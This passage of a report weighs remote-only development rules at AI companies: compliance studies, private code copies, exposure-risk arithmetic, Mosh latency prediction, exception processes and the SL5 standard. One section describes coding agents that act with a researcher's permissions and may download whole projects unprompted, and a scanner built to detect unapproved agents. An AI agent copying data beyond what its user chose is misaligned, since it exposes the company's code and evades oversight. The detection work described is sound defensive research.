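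| Factor | All studies | General policies | Specific policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 | – | – |
| Belief that other people expect compliance | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Cost or inconvenience of complying | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rewards | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.15 |

Overall, attitudes and other people's expectations predicted compliance better than inconvenience did. If the −0.33 is read as a correlation, inconvenience accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in compliance. But attitude isn't an entirely separate cause, since people may dislike a rule because it is inconvenient.

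The order changes for specific policies because other people's expectations mattered much less, while inconvenience mattered about as much as it did for general policies. Remote-only development is a specific rule, so its inconvenience may matter more than the overall figures suggest. This comparison is tentative because each figure may come from only a few studies, and none of the specific rules resembled a ban on local code.

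These studies also relied on self-reports. Twenty-one measured whether people intended to comply and five measured whether they said they already did, with one study measuring both. An employee may intend to keep code on the server but still copy it to a laptop when the hotel Wi-Fi fails.

Cram and colleagues had no category for habit, deadlines or ignorance of the rule, so we can't tell from their results whether inconvenience matters more than those causes. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2012 study by Vance and colleagues that found habit to be important in compliance. A researcher who has copied a project to a laptop before every trip for five years might do so again without thinking. If habit is the main cause, such copying should decline as people get used to the rule, whereas if inconvenience is the main cause, it should continue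 for as long as the remote tools are slow. A company could check this by counting the private copies it finds each month after a ban.

Deadlines probably make inconvenience harder to tolerate, because a wait that is harmless in an ordinary week could make someone miss a conference deadline. The daily survey's findings on stress support this indirectly, but the survey didn't isolate the effect of deadlines. A rise in private copies just before major deadlines would be better evidence, especially if the servers were no slower than usual.

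Colleagues can encourage people to follow rules or break them. In the multinational company, 20 participants said colleagues' actions made them behave more securely. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked. But another participant had learned from others how to get a blocked file past the company's filter. In Posey and Shoss's survey, about 18 per cent of violations were attempts to help a colleague. If one researcher on a team has a fast local set-up, others may soon ask for a copy.

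People also break some rules because they don't know about them. In Kirlappos and colleagues' study, 62 of the 118 participants said that the company didn't communicate enough about security. Researchers are unlikely to miss a ban on local code, but they might not know that it covers saved notebook output or an editor's recovery files. Better tools would do little to prevent such mistakes.

Ertan and colleagues consider the research on everyday security behaviour inconsistent and poor, and they recommend no definite remedy. The research supports the modest conclusion that inconvenience makes workarounds more likely. None of these studies changed how inconvenient a rule was and then counted workarounds, so they can't show how many more researchers would keep copies if, for example, the round-trip time rose by 100 ms.

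### Private copies, personal accounts and unapproved AI tools

Researchers who work around security rules usually put code or data somewhere more convenient, such as a laptop or a personal account with an online storage or notebook service. A copy on a company laptop is usually less serious, because the company can at least encrypt and wipe the machine, whereas it may not know about files in a personal account.

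Using unapproved AI tools is a newer workaround. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), by Canale and Soulis, cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people. In it, 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. In 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Staff at an AI company have good in-house models, which should reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools, but they may still prefer another company's coding agent.

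People may also use an unapproved tool to do something the approved one can't. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university employee whose approved AI assistant couldn't process a large spending log. The employee privately wrote an unofficial program to summarise the log first. This is one person's account, but it shows that a fast connection wouldn't remove every reason for a workaround.

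Coding agents increase the risk because they act with the user's permissions. A chatbot receives only what someone pastes into it, but an agent on a researcher's laptop can run commands, so it may be able to copy files from the server if the researcher can. It might download a whole project to search it faster, without the researcher deciding to make a private copy.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also make unapproved software multiply. With agents, small tools take almost no effort to build, and agents leave behind scripts and automations, some of which can create more. If every ten such tools lead to three new ones a month and the company removes two of every ten, the total grows by 10 per cent a month and doubles in just over seven months. If the company removes four of every ten, the total shrinks. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument,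 not a measurement.

They also cite a software vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43 per cent of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 50.8 per cent had installed at least one program that connects agents to other tools or data. Employers may have approved many of these installations, so the figures measure how common the tools are rather than how often people break rules.

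Canale and Soulis built a program that scans Windows computers every hour for unapproved AI agents. It looks for connections to known AI services along with other traces, such as configuration files. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because ordinary software installers also connect to the internet and run commands. When the program finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

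They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and a range of ordinary programs, repeating each test five times. It detected every agent in most of the runs. It raised no alarm about programs that behaved like agents but used other online services, whereas two simpler detectors flagged all of them. An intermittently active agent appeared in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching such an agent (1 − (2/3)⁸). By then the agent might already have sent the code to an outside service.

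### How much risk a few private copies bring back

Even a small number of private copies can undo much of the protection. Suppose a company has 500 researchers, and each laptop has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the laptops are compromised independently of each other, the chance that at least one compromised laptop holds the code is:

chance of exposure = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of laptops with a copy.

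| Share of researchers with a copy | Laptops with a copy | Yearly chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 99% |
| 50% | 250 | 92% |
| 10% | 50 | 39% |
| 2% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1% |

A ban that only half the researchers obey achieves very little, because the chance of exposure in a year falls only from 99 to 92 per cent. If 98 per cent obey, ten copies remain and the chance falls to about 10 per cent a year, but over five years those copies would still give a 39 per cent chance of at least one exposure.

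The independence assumption matters because one flaw in software that every laptop runs could let an attacker into all of them at once. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 500 laptops are compromised, and otherwise none are. The chance of exposure is then 1 per cent whether 500 researchers keep copies or only ten do, so a ban that ten people ignore doesn't reduce it.

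The table also assumes that researchers with private copies have ordinary laptops. If they put off updates or keep the code on poorly protected personal machines, the yearly chance of exposure might be 5 per cent for each laptop instead of 1 per cent. Ten copies would then give a 40 per cent chance of exposure each year. An attacker who knew which researchers travelled most could raise it further by targeting them.

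The average number of exposed copies overstates the ban's benefit. The ban cuts that average fiftyfold, from five a year to 0.1, but it cuts the chance of at least one exposure only about tenfold. That chance is the more relevant figure if a single theft is enough. Whoever steals a full set of weights can run the model and make more copies, and the company can't take them back, so a second theft would add almost nothing to the damage.

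Most private copies would be less valuable than that. The weights of a leading model are too large for most laptops, and a researcher's folder may hold only one project or an old version of the code. But if the company's main advantage is a training method that fits in a few lines of code, one forgotten script could reveal it.

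## Design choices that reduce the pressure

Threats of punishment are unlikely to remove the last few private copies. In Cram and colleagues' analysis, the severity of punishment was almost unrelated to compliance with specific rules, while inconvenience was moderately related to it. A company can reduce inconvenience by making the servers faster and more reliable, supplying better tools, or applying the rule to less material. Most of these choices reduce protection somewhat.

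### Reducing delay

If the editor window runs on the laptop, typing and scrolling don't depend on the network. *Achieving low latency remote development* (2022), by the software company Coder, recommends this over streaming a whole desktop wherever possible, although Coder sells remote workspaces and has an interest in making them look fast. Running the window locally is less secure than streaming because the text of every open file sits in the laptop's memory. A company could limit this exposure by using local editor windows for ordinary research code and streaming the desktop only for the few repositories that hold its most valuable methods, so that researchers would have slow typing only in those repositories.

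Placing servers near users shortens every round trip. Coder lets its own engineers choose between servers in the United States, Britain, Spain and Australia. It also connects each laptop directly to its workspace instead of through a relay, which cut the average round-trip time from 61 to 30 ms. (Coder calls this a 68 per cent reduction, but its figures give 51 per cent.) With pixel streaming, MacKenzie and Ware's formula predicts that cutting lag by 31 ms would save about 0.13 seconds on each click of the 24-pixel button. However, the company must also secure each new region, possibly under another country's laws, and a direct connection may bypass a relay where the company could have logged or blocked traffic.

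#### How Mosh predicts what the server will show

Researchers who prefer a terminal can avoid much of the delay with Mosh, a free program that replaces SSH after login. Mosh predicts the effect of each key press and shows the prediction before the server replies (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2012). Suppose a researcher in Pittsburgh uses a server in Hong Kong with a round-trip time of 223 ms and types *python* at expert speed, one letter every 145 ms. Over SSH, she would type each letter before the previous one appeared.

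1. The researcher presses *p*. Mosh sends the key press to the server and guesses that a *p* will appear at the cursor. It keeps the guess hidden, because it doesn't yet know whether the program on the server displays what people type.
2. The researcher presses *y*. Mosh makes another hidden guess and puts it in the same group, called an epoch. It expects the guesses in a group to be either all right or all wrong.
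3. After about 223 ms, the server's screen arrives with the *p* where Mosh expected it. Mosh now trusts the whole group, so it shows the *y* as well and displays each further letter as soon as the researcher types it. On slow connections it underlines letters that the server hasn't confirmed.
4. The researcher presses Enter. Mosh starts a new group and hides its guesses again, because the next thing on the screen could be a request for a password, which the server would not display.
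5. If the server's screen ever differs from a guess, Mosh removes the group's guesses and shows the server's version. A wrong letter therefore stays visible for about one round trip at most.

Early versions of Mosh sometimes removed a correctly predicted letter and then put it back, because the program on the server had been slow to display it. The server now waits 50 ms for the letter to appear before signaling the laptop to check its prediction. Mosh also predicts the effects of the backspace and left and right arrow keys, according to a longer draft of Winstein and Balakrishnan's paper, which should make small corrections less awkward when the connection is slow.

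To test the method, Winstein and Balakrishnan collected recordings of 9,986 key presses from six people during about 40 hours of normal terminal use. They then replayed the recordings through SSH and Mosh on several connections and measured how long each key press took to have a visible effect.

| Connection | SSH, median | Mosh, median | SSH, average | Mosh, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3G mobile network with a half-second round trip | 503 ms | Under 5 ms | 515 ms | 173 ms |
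| Massachusetts to Singapore by cable | 273 ms | Under 5 ms | 272 ms | 86 ms |
| LTE mobile network during a large download | 5,360 ms | Under 5 ms | 5,030 ms | 1,700 ms |

Mosh showed the effect of about 70 per cent of key presses at once, which is why the median is so low. Most of the rest were commands such as moving to the next email, and these took about as long as with SSH. On the 3G network, 0.9 per cent of key presses produced a wrong guess.

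The averages are a better guide to the time saved. If the six people had waited for every key press to take effect, Mosh would have saved them about 57 minutes over the 40 hours on the 3G network, or less than 1.5 minutes per hour. The true saving would be smaller, because people keep typing while they wait. But people may value the smoother typing more than the time saved.

The trial is limited evidence about researchers. It replayed old recordings, so nobody typed with Mosh during the test or said how it felt. The recordings included email and chat as well as text editors, and Mosh may guess correctly less often for a programmer who moves around a file with Vim commands. Mosh also made response times less even. On the Singapore connection, their standard deviation rose from 9 to 132 ms because some responses were instant and others took the full round trip. Players in Cilley and colleagues'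 study disliked uneven delay in a game, though waiting for a menu command is probably less annoying than a stuttering picture.

Mosh's prediction barely weakens protection, because the laptop receives only the text on the screen, as with SSH. But Mosh normally starts each session with an SSH login, so a company that wants to prevent file copying still has to restrict what that login can do.

### Keeping work going when the connection fails

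Mosh sessions also survive a lost connection. The server identifies the laptop by its encrypted messages instead of its network address, and sends replies to wherever the newest valid message came from. A researcher can close the laptop at the office, open it at home and resume the same session without logging in again. The laptop and server also exchange a short signal about every three seconds, so Mosh can warn the researcher when the connection is lost.

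Mosh also reduces waiting on bad connections. Winstein and Balakrishnan tested it against SSH on a network that lost half of all round trips, with Mosh's predictions switched off so that only the connection method differed. The average response took 16.8 seconds with SSH and 0.33 seconds with Mosh. SSH waits longer after each failed attempt to resend data, while Mosh retries quickly and skips screens that are already out of date.

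Because Mosh skips old screens, it may send only the last screenful when a training script prints 5,000 lines, so the researcher can't scroll back through the rest. Running tmux on the server solves this by keeping the earlier lines there. It also lets the researcher return to the session after the laptop crashes. Mosh's website shows how to reopen such a session with a single command using screen, a similar program.

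A session that resumes by itself will also resume for a thief who takes the laptop while it is unlocked. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the hardware key after a break, which takes a few seconds. Programs on the server should keep running while the server waits for the key, so that the check doesn't end an hour-long debugging session.

#### A second region

Companies can also keep a copy of the code and a supply of ready servers in a second cloud region, so that researchers can start a new environment there if the main region fails. If the main region works 99.9 per cent of the time, this backup saves each researcher at most two hours a year. It is more useful as insurance against a failure like the one at Amazon Web Services in October 2025.

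A second region doesn't help if both regions rely on the same service and it fails. GitHub's remote workspaces, for example, failed in every region on 29 October 2025. Researchers who switch to the second region may also lose changes that hadn't yet been copied there.

Duplicating code is easier to justify than duplicating weights, which RAND wants companies to keep in a few central locations at SL3. The second copy of the code still needs the same protection as the first, or attackers will target the weaker site.

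#### Encrypted copies for travel

A researcher going on a long flight could take a temporary copy of one project. Before the trip, the researcher would pick the files, and software would check that none were in a category that has to stay on the servers. It would then encrypt the copy with a key used only for that copy and put it on a company laptop. After the trip, the software would upload the changes to the servers and delete the copy.

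Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe copies that expire after a time limit, at the end of a project, or when the device can no longer reach the network. For travel, the company would have to use the time limit, because a copy that expires without a network would disappear soon after take-off. The laptop's security hardware would need to support the limit, because otherwise a thief might extend it by setting the clock back. If the key to the files expired before landing, border officials at the destination could not make the researcher open them.

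Expiry does not stop a hacker who already controls the laptop from copying the files while they are open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest giving each recipient's copy a unique mark. This would help the company trace a leak to a particular trip, but only after it had happened.

To use the copy, the researcher also needs a working environment on the laptop. Coder recommends defining environments with standard tools so that the same one can run on a server or, more slowly, on a laptop. Without this, a researcher on a plane might have the code but not the libraries to run it.

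Better in-flight internet makes travel copies less useful. With a remote editor and a low-orbit satellite link, the researcher with six long trips a year would lose less than half an hour of coding. If the company allows remote work on these flights, a travel copy would save very little time relative to the risk it adds. There seem to be no published trials of travel copies among researchers.

### Making the server as convenient as the laptop

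Researchers lose less time on a rebuilt server if their settings carry over. The company can keep each person's editor settings, command names and command history in permanent storage and load them onto every new machine, as Slack did for its engineers.

According to VS Code's *Supporting Remote Development and GitHub Codespaces*, the editor automatically runs each extension on the laptop or the server, whichever suits it. The versions of VS Code on the two machines must match exactly, so updating it on the laptop could lock a researcher out of a server that can't download the new version. A company can avoid this by releasing updates to both at the same time.

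Personal settings carry a security risk because some of them are programs. An editor extension on the server may be able to read all the code the researcher can, and a harmful one could try to send it out. The company can keep a list of approved extensions and block unknown internet connections from the server. But if approval takes weeks, researchers will miss the tools they had on their laptops.

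The company can reduce the awkward set-up for debugging on several GPUs to one command. The researcher would name the process to inspect, and the command would open the debugger's port for that process only, make the encrypted connection and raise the ten-minute limit that normally ends a paused job. Because the command would always protect the port, it might improve security as well as save time.

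For plotting, the company can provide a browser tool that receives a small summary of the data and redraws the plot on the laptop. Hovering and brushing would then be fast, but the summary would leave the server. If the summary is too sensitive for that, the company can move the plotting server closer to the researchers or show earlier results side by side. The second option helped people in Wu and colleagues' experiments when each result took several seconds.

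Ready-made environments, such as Slack's pool of prepared servers, save time at the start of a task but cost money to prepare. If the company updates the pool every night, the environments may also be safer than laptops that researchers have put off updating. But one infected template would reach every researcher, so the company has to check it especially carefully.

Slack's timings are good evidence for ready-made environments. The evidence for the other tools is mostly indirect, because studies of notebooks and debugging describe what people struggle with but don't test these tools.

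### Choosing what has to stay on the servers

A narrower rule would keep weights and the most sensitive code on the servers but allow public libraries, toy models and synthetic data on laptops. This can remove some of these problems altogether. For example, researchers don't need a remote debugger for a public library they can run on their laptops.

The names of these categories can be misleading. A toy model's weights may be worthless, but its training script could reveal a secret method in a few lines. Synthetic (program-generated) data can also be sensitive. Thiergart and colleagues count the outputs of protected models among the assets to defend, because others could use them to train an imitation. A dataset written by the company's best model may therefore be unsuitable for a laptop even though it contains no real person's details.

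| Material | Suitable place | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public libraries | Laptop | Whether the company has added private changes |
| Toy models | Laptop, if the method is public | Whether the script contains a secret method |
| Synthetic data | Laptop, if a simple public program made it | Whether it came from a protected model or private data |
| Ordinary internal code | Server with a remote editor; a travel copy on request | Whether files reveal a more sensitive project |
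| Secret training methods | Server, possibly with pixel streaming | Who needs to read them |
| Weights of leading models | Server only | Whether a task needs the weights or only the model's answers |

UK Biobank lets researchers generate synthetic data from published summary statistics or by simulation, but not by shuffling the ID numbers in real records. Researchers must also describe how they made the data and avoid ID numbers that look like real ones. An AI company could ask for the program that produced a dataset, which is easier to judge than millions of rows. Its leak scanners would also raise fewer false alarms if synthetic ID numbers used a different format from real ones.

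#### Who decides

The person who wrote the code knows best what is in it but may underestimate its value, or choose a low label to avoid inconvenience. Security staff don't have that motive, but few of them can tell whether a change to a training script is an important discovery. It makes sense for the author to propose a label, the research lead responsible for the method to confirm it, and security staff to check a sample.

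At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for formal labels based on competitive impact and security risk. Each restricted area has a list of people who may enter it, and in their example its owner decides what may leave. A researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data receives a summary written by someone inside the area instead of the recipe itself. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. The operating system also tracks the summary, so documents based on it inherit its restrictions. This prevents someone from removing a label by pasting the text into a new file, but it can also put unnecessary restrictions on harmless notes.

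Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. Suppose that keeping a folder on a laptop saves a researcher 20 hours a year, worth $5,000 at $250 an hour. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example the recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so take $200 million as the loss if someone steals it. With a 1 per cent yearly chance that the laptop is compromised, a folder that does contain the recipe has an expected loss of $2 million a year. The laptop copy is then worthwhile only if the chance that the folder contains the recipe is below:

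$5,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400

If the worst thing the folder could contain were worth $1 million, the same calculation would give 50 per cent. So a company should restrict doubtful files near its most valuable methods and be more relaxed elsewhere. If it restricts everything, the lost hours add up across hundreds of researchers, even though each restriction looks safe on its own, and people may stop taking the labels seriously.

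#### The boundary inside the SL5 network

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, shows that dividing material can also help when nothing is on a laptop. It puts all protected work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, isolated areas called Weight Enclaves hold the weights of protected models. The standard bans interactive coding there, and all code has to pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run. Elsewhere on the network, researchers can prototype quickly and run code without a full human review, as long as it runs on confined machines with limited privileges.

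This spares many researchers the strictest rules, but not those who study how models work internally. Their research often needs direct access to the weights, so it has to happen inside an enclave. Because hardware limits outgoing data, they may get summaries of a model's activations instead of the full numbers. They would also have to wait for tests and a signature before running each new line of analysis. They could develop their methods on a lower-risk model outside the enclave and take only the finished code inside.

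### Exceptions and checks

Even a well-designed rule will sometimes block reasonable work, and a slow exception process encourages people to bypass the rule. UK Biobank's exemptions committee met only four times a year, which is too infrequent for a researcher who needs an answer before a flight in a few days.

In a faster process, the researcher would name the files, the reason and the number of days of access needed. Software could approve low-risk requests immediately and send the others to the person responsible for the material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar for administrators at level 3, who receive extra powers for a stated task and lose them automatically when the time is up. The system records each use of those powers.

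Human review takes little staff time if requests are small. If 500 researchers each make two requests a month and each review takes five minutes, reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, or a little over half of one person's working time. But researchers will still be delayed if reviewers take two days to look at each request, so the company should measure waiting time as well as reviewers' workload.

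Records can also show where the rule is badly designed. Thirty requests for the same plotting data suggest that the server needs a better plotting tool. One person's requests for code from six unrelated projects may be more worrying, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend alerts for unusual transfers of this sort.

#### Cleaning notebooks and checking files

Git can run a small program that removes a notebook's saved output whenever a researcher commits a change, so that the output doesn't leak sensitive data. Git still tracks the code's history, while the plots and tables stay on the server. Colleagues who want to see the results have to open the server's copy or rerun the notebook, which may take hours if it trains a model. A company can avoid most of that extra work by storing the latest results in a protected place and linking to them from the notebook.

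Removing output doesn't remove secrets that someone typed into the code, or old output already in Git's history. UK Biobank's checking program therefore searches a project's earlier versions as well as its current files. A check on files before they leave the server, like the one UK Biobank plans, can look for both problems. It can still miss disguised data, and false alarms delay harmless files. An AI company could reduce the number of checks by letting colleagues share results on the server.

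UK Biobank threatens permanent bans and legal action against institutions for breaking its code-sharing policy. These threats may make researchers more careful before they publish, but they may also make someone who has already uploaded the wrong file afraid to report it. An AI company can treat an accident reported within the hour differently from a copy hidden for a year.

#### Measuring complaints and lost time

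The company can record how long the editor takes to respond, how many minutes people spend disconnected, how long environments take to start and how long requests wait. Complaints help explain the numbers. At Discord, requests for help with lag stopped after changes to the platform, which was a sign that the problem had eased.

Complaints alone are a poor measure because researchers may not realise that delay affects them, as in Liu and Heer's experiment, or may stop complaining once they find a workaround. A company could learn more by giving an improvement to half its teams first and comparing waiting times, finished work and private copies between the two halves. Researchers are more likely to cooperate if the company tells them what it records and doesn't use the results to judge individuals.

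### Trying secure tools before they are compulsory

In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), Yonatan Cale argues that companies should start preparing for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, before they need the security. Much of the advice also applies to remote-only development.

One of Cale's examples is a secure way to use model weights. The security team builds a simple first version and asks researchers to try it. If the researchers say it gets in the way too much, they go back to their usual method while the team works on the next version. By the time the secure method becomes mandatory, researchers have already found many of its faults. If the company waits for an emergency, everyone has to use whatever the security team can build in a hurry.

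Cale also suggests recording, with employees' consent, which websites they use for work, and finding a replacement for each. The company could download a copy of Wikipedia, for instance, and buy some employees a separate computer for social media. Some preparations don't affect anyone's work, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. Cale assumes that the security team is short of attention but has money, so it can delegate many of these projects.

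The essay is short, reports no trial at an AI company, and uses what Cale calls toy examples. Experience at Slack and Discord gives the idea some support. Slack's engineers tried remote servers voluntarily before most of them switched, while Discord discovered serious connection problems after a compulsory move. The companies differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the voluntary trial explains the different results.

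The task force behind the SL5 Standard takes a similar approach to timing. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months. The first draft of the standard therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as secure buildings and new hardware, which a company can prepare without immediately imposing the full restrictions on its researchers.

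Thiergart and colleagues aim for both strong security and "operational effectiveness", and they ask for creative designs that achieve both. They also say that new evidence may change what the standard demands. Making productivity a goal is more helpful than leaving it to others, but the draft doesn't estimate how many hours of work would be lost under its rules. Some would clearly slow work down a lot, including the ban on wireless devices and video calls in protected areas and the requirement that at least two authorised people be present there at all times.

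### Whether trials and exceptions help a capable state

One objection is that a state's hackers need only one gap, and as long as researchers can fall back on their laptops, the old copies can still be stolen. Attackers could also exploit the exception process by recruiting an employee to request one project after another, or by causing an outage in the hope that the company will allow local copies until the servers return. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this reasoning at level 5, where the rules allow no exceptions, even during outages.

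In the earlier example of 500 laptops, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of being compromised, delaying a ban for a six-month trial while everyone kept a copy would carry about a 92 per cent chance of at least one exposure. But a hurried ban that only half the researchers obeyed would carry the same chance every year. A trial is worthwhile if the company sets an end date and the trial leads to a rule that nearly everyone follows. The company can also ban weights on laptops immediately and limit the trial to less valuable code.

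Approved exceptions can also be less risky than hidden copies. Ten hidden copies kept all year give about a 10 per cent yearly chance of exposure. Fifty approved copies kept for a week each add up to about one copy kept for a year, so the chance is about 1 per cent. If travel makes a laptop five times as risky, the chance rises to about 5 per cent, still half that of the hidden copies. The company also knows where the approved copies are and can make sure they contain no weights.

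This reply works only if approved copies replace hidden ones. If researchers keep their hidden copies and request travel copies too, the exceptions only add risk. The averages are also valid only if attackers don't time their attacks. A capable state may know which researcher is travelling and search that person's hotel room that week.

Exceptions therefore make more sense for a company defending against criminals and ordinary hackers than for one defending against the most capable states. A company aiming for SL2 or SL3 can reasonably allow a few short-lived copies of limited code. At SL4 it would have to end work in hotels and on planes anyway, and at SL5 it could allow no exceptions. Before it adopts those levels, it can still have researchers test the tools on toy models and public code, which puts nothing valuable at risk.

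### The choices compared

No one seems to have published counts of private copies before and after any of these changes. The evidence in the table covers time, reliability or leaks, so any effect on workarounds is an inference.

| Choice | How it works | Cost it reduces | Protection it gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local editor window | The laptop displays and edits text; the server stores and runs it | Typing and scrolling delay | Open files are in the laptop's memory | Good for wide use; no controlled timings |
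| Servers near users | Researchers connect to the closest region | All network delay | More sites to guard | Strong for delay; weak for finished work |
| Predicted keystrokes | Mosh shows likely results before the server replies | Typing delay in terminals | Almost none beyond SSH access | Good timings from six people's recordings |
| Lasting sessions | The session resumes after a break | Restarting and reconnecting | A thief may resume an unlocked session | Good network tests; no measure of work saved |
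| Second region | Spare servers hold a second copy of the code | Regional outages | Another copy to protect | Outage records support it; savings are usually small |
| Travel copies | Limited code goes on a laptop under a key that expires | Time offline on trips | Code is exposed during the trip | No published trials found |
| Personal settings | Each new server loads the researcher's set-up | Repeated set-up and missing tools | Harmful extensions may read code | Company accounts only |
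| Supported plotting and debugging | Browser plots and a single debugging command | Slow exploration and awkward set-up | Plot summaries may reach the laptop | Good for fast brushing; indirect for the rest |
| Ready-made environments | Prepared servers wait in a pool | Starting time | One bad template affects everyone | Good company timings |
| Division by sensitivity | Only valuable material has to stay on servers | All costs for harmless work | Wrong labels expose secrets | Expert judgement |
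| Fast recorded exceptions | Short permissions expire automatically | Waiting for approval | Attackers may misuse the process | Field studies show the need; no test of the remedy |
| Notebook cleaning | Software removes saved output from recorded code | Slow checks and accidental leaks | None, but colleagues may have to rerun code | Leaks show the need; no measured effect |
| Output checks | People or software inspect files before release | The need to ban all downloads | Disguised data may get through | Operators' experience; automated checks are unproven |
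| Early trials | Researchers test tools and can return to old ones | Disruption when the rule begins | Old copies remain during the trial | Cale's argument and company experience |
| Measuring lost time | The company records waits, complaints and private copies | Problems that nobody reports | None, if the records are secure | Experiments show why complaints aren't enough |
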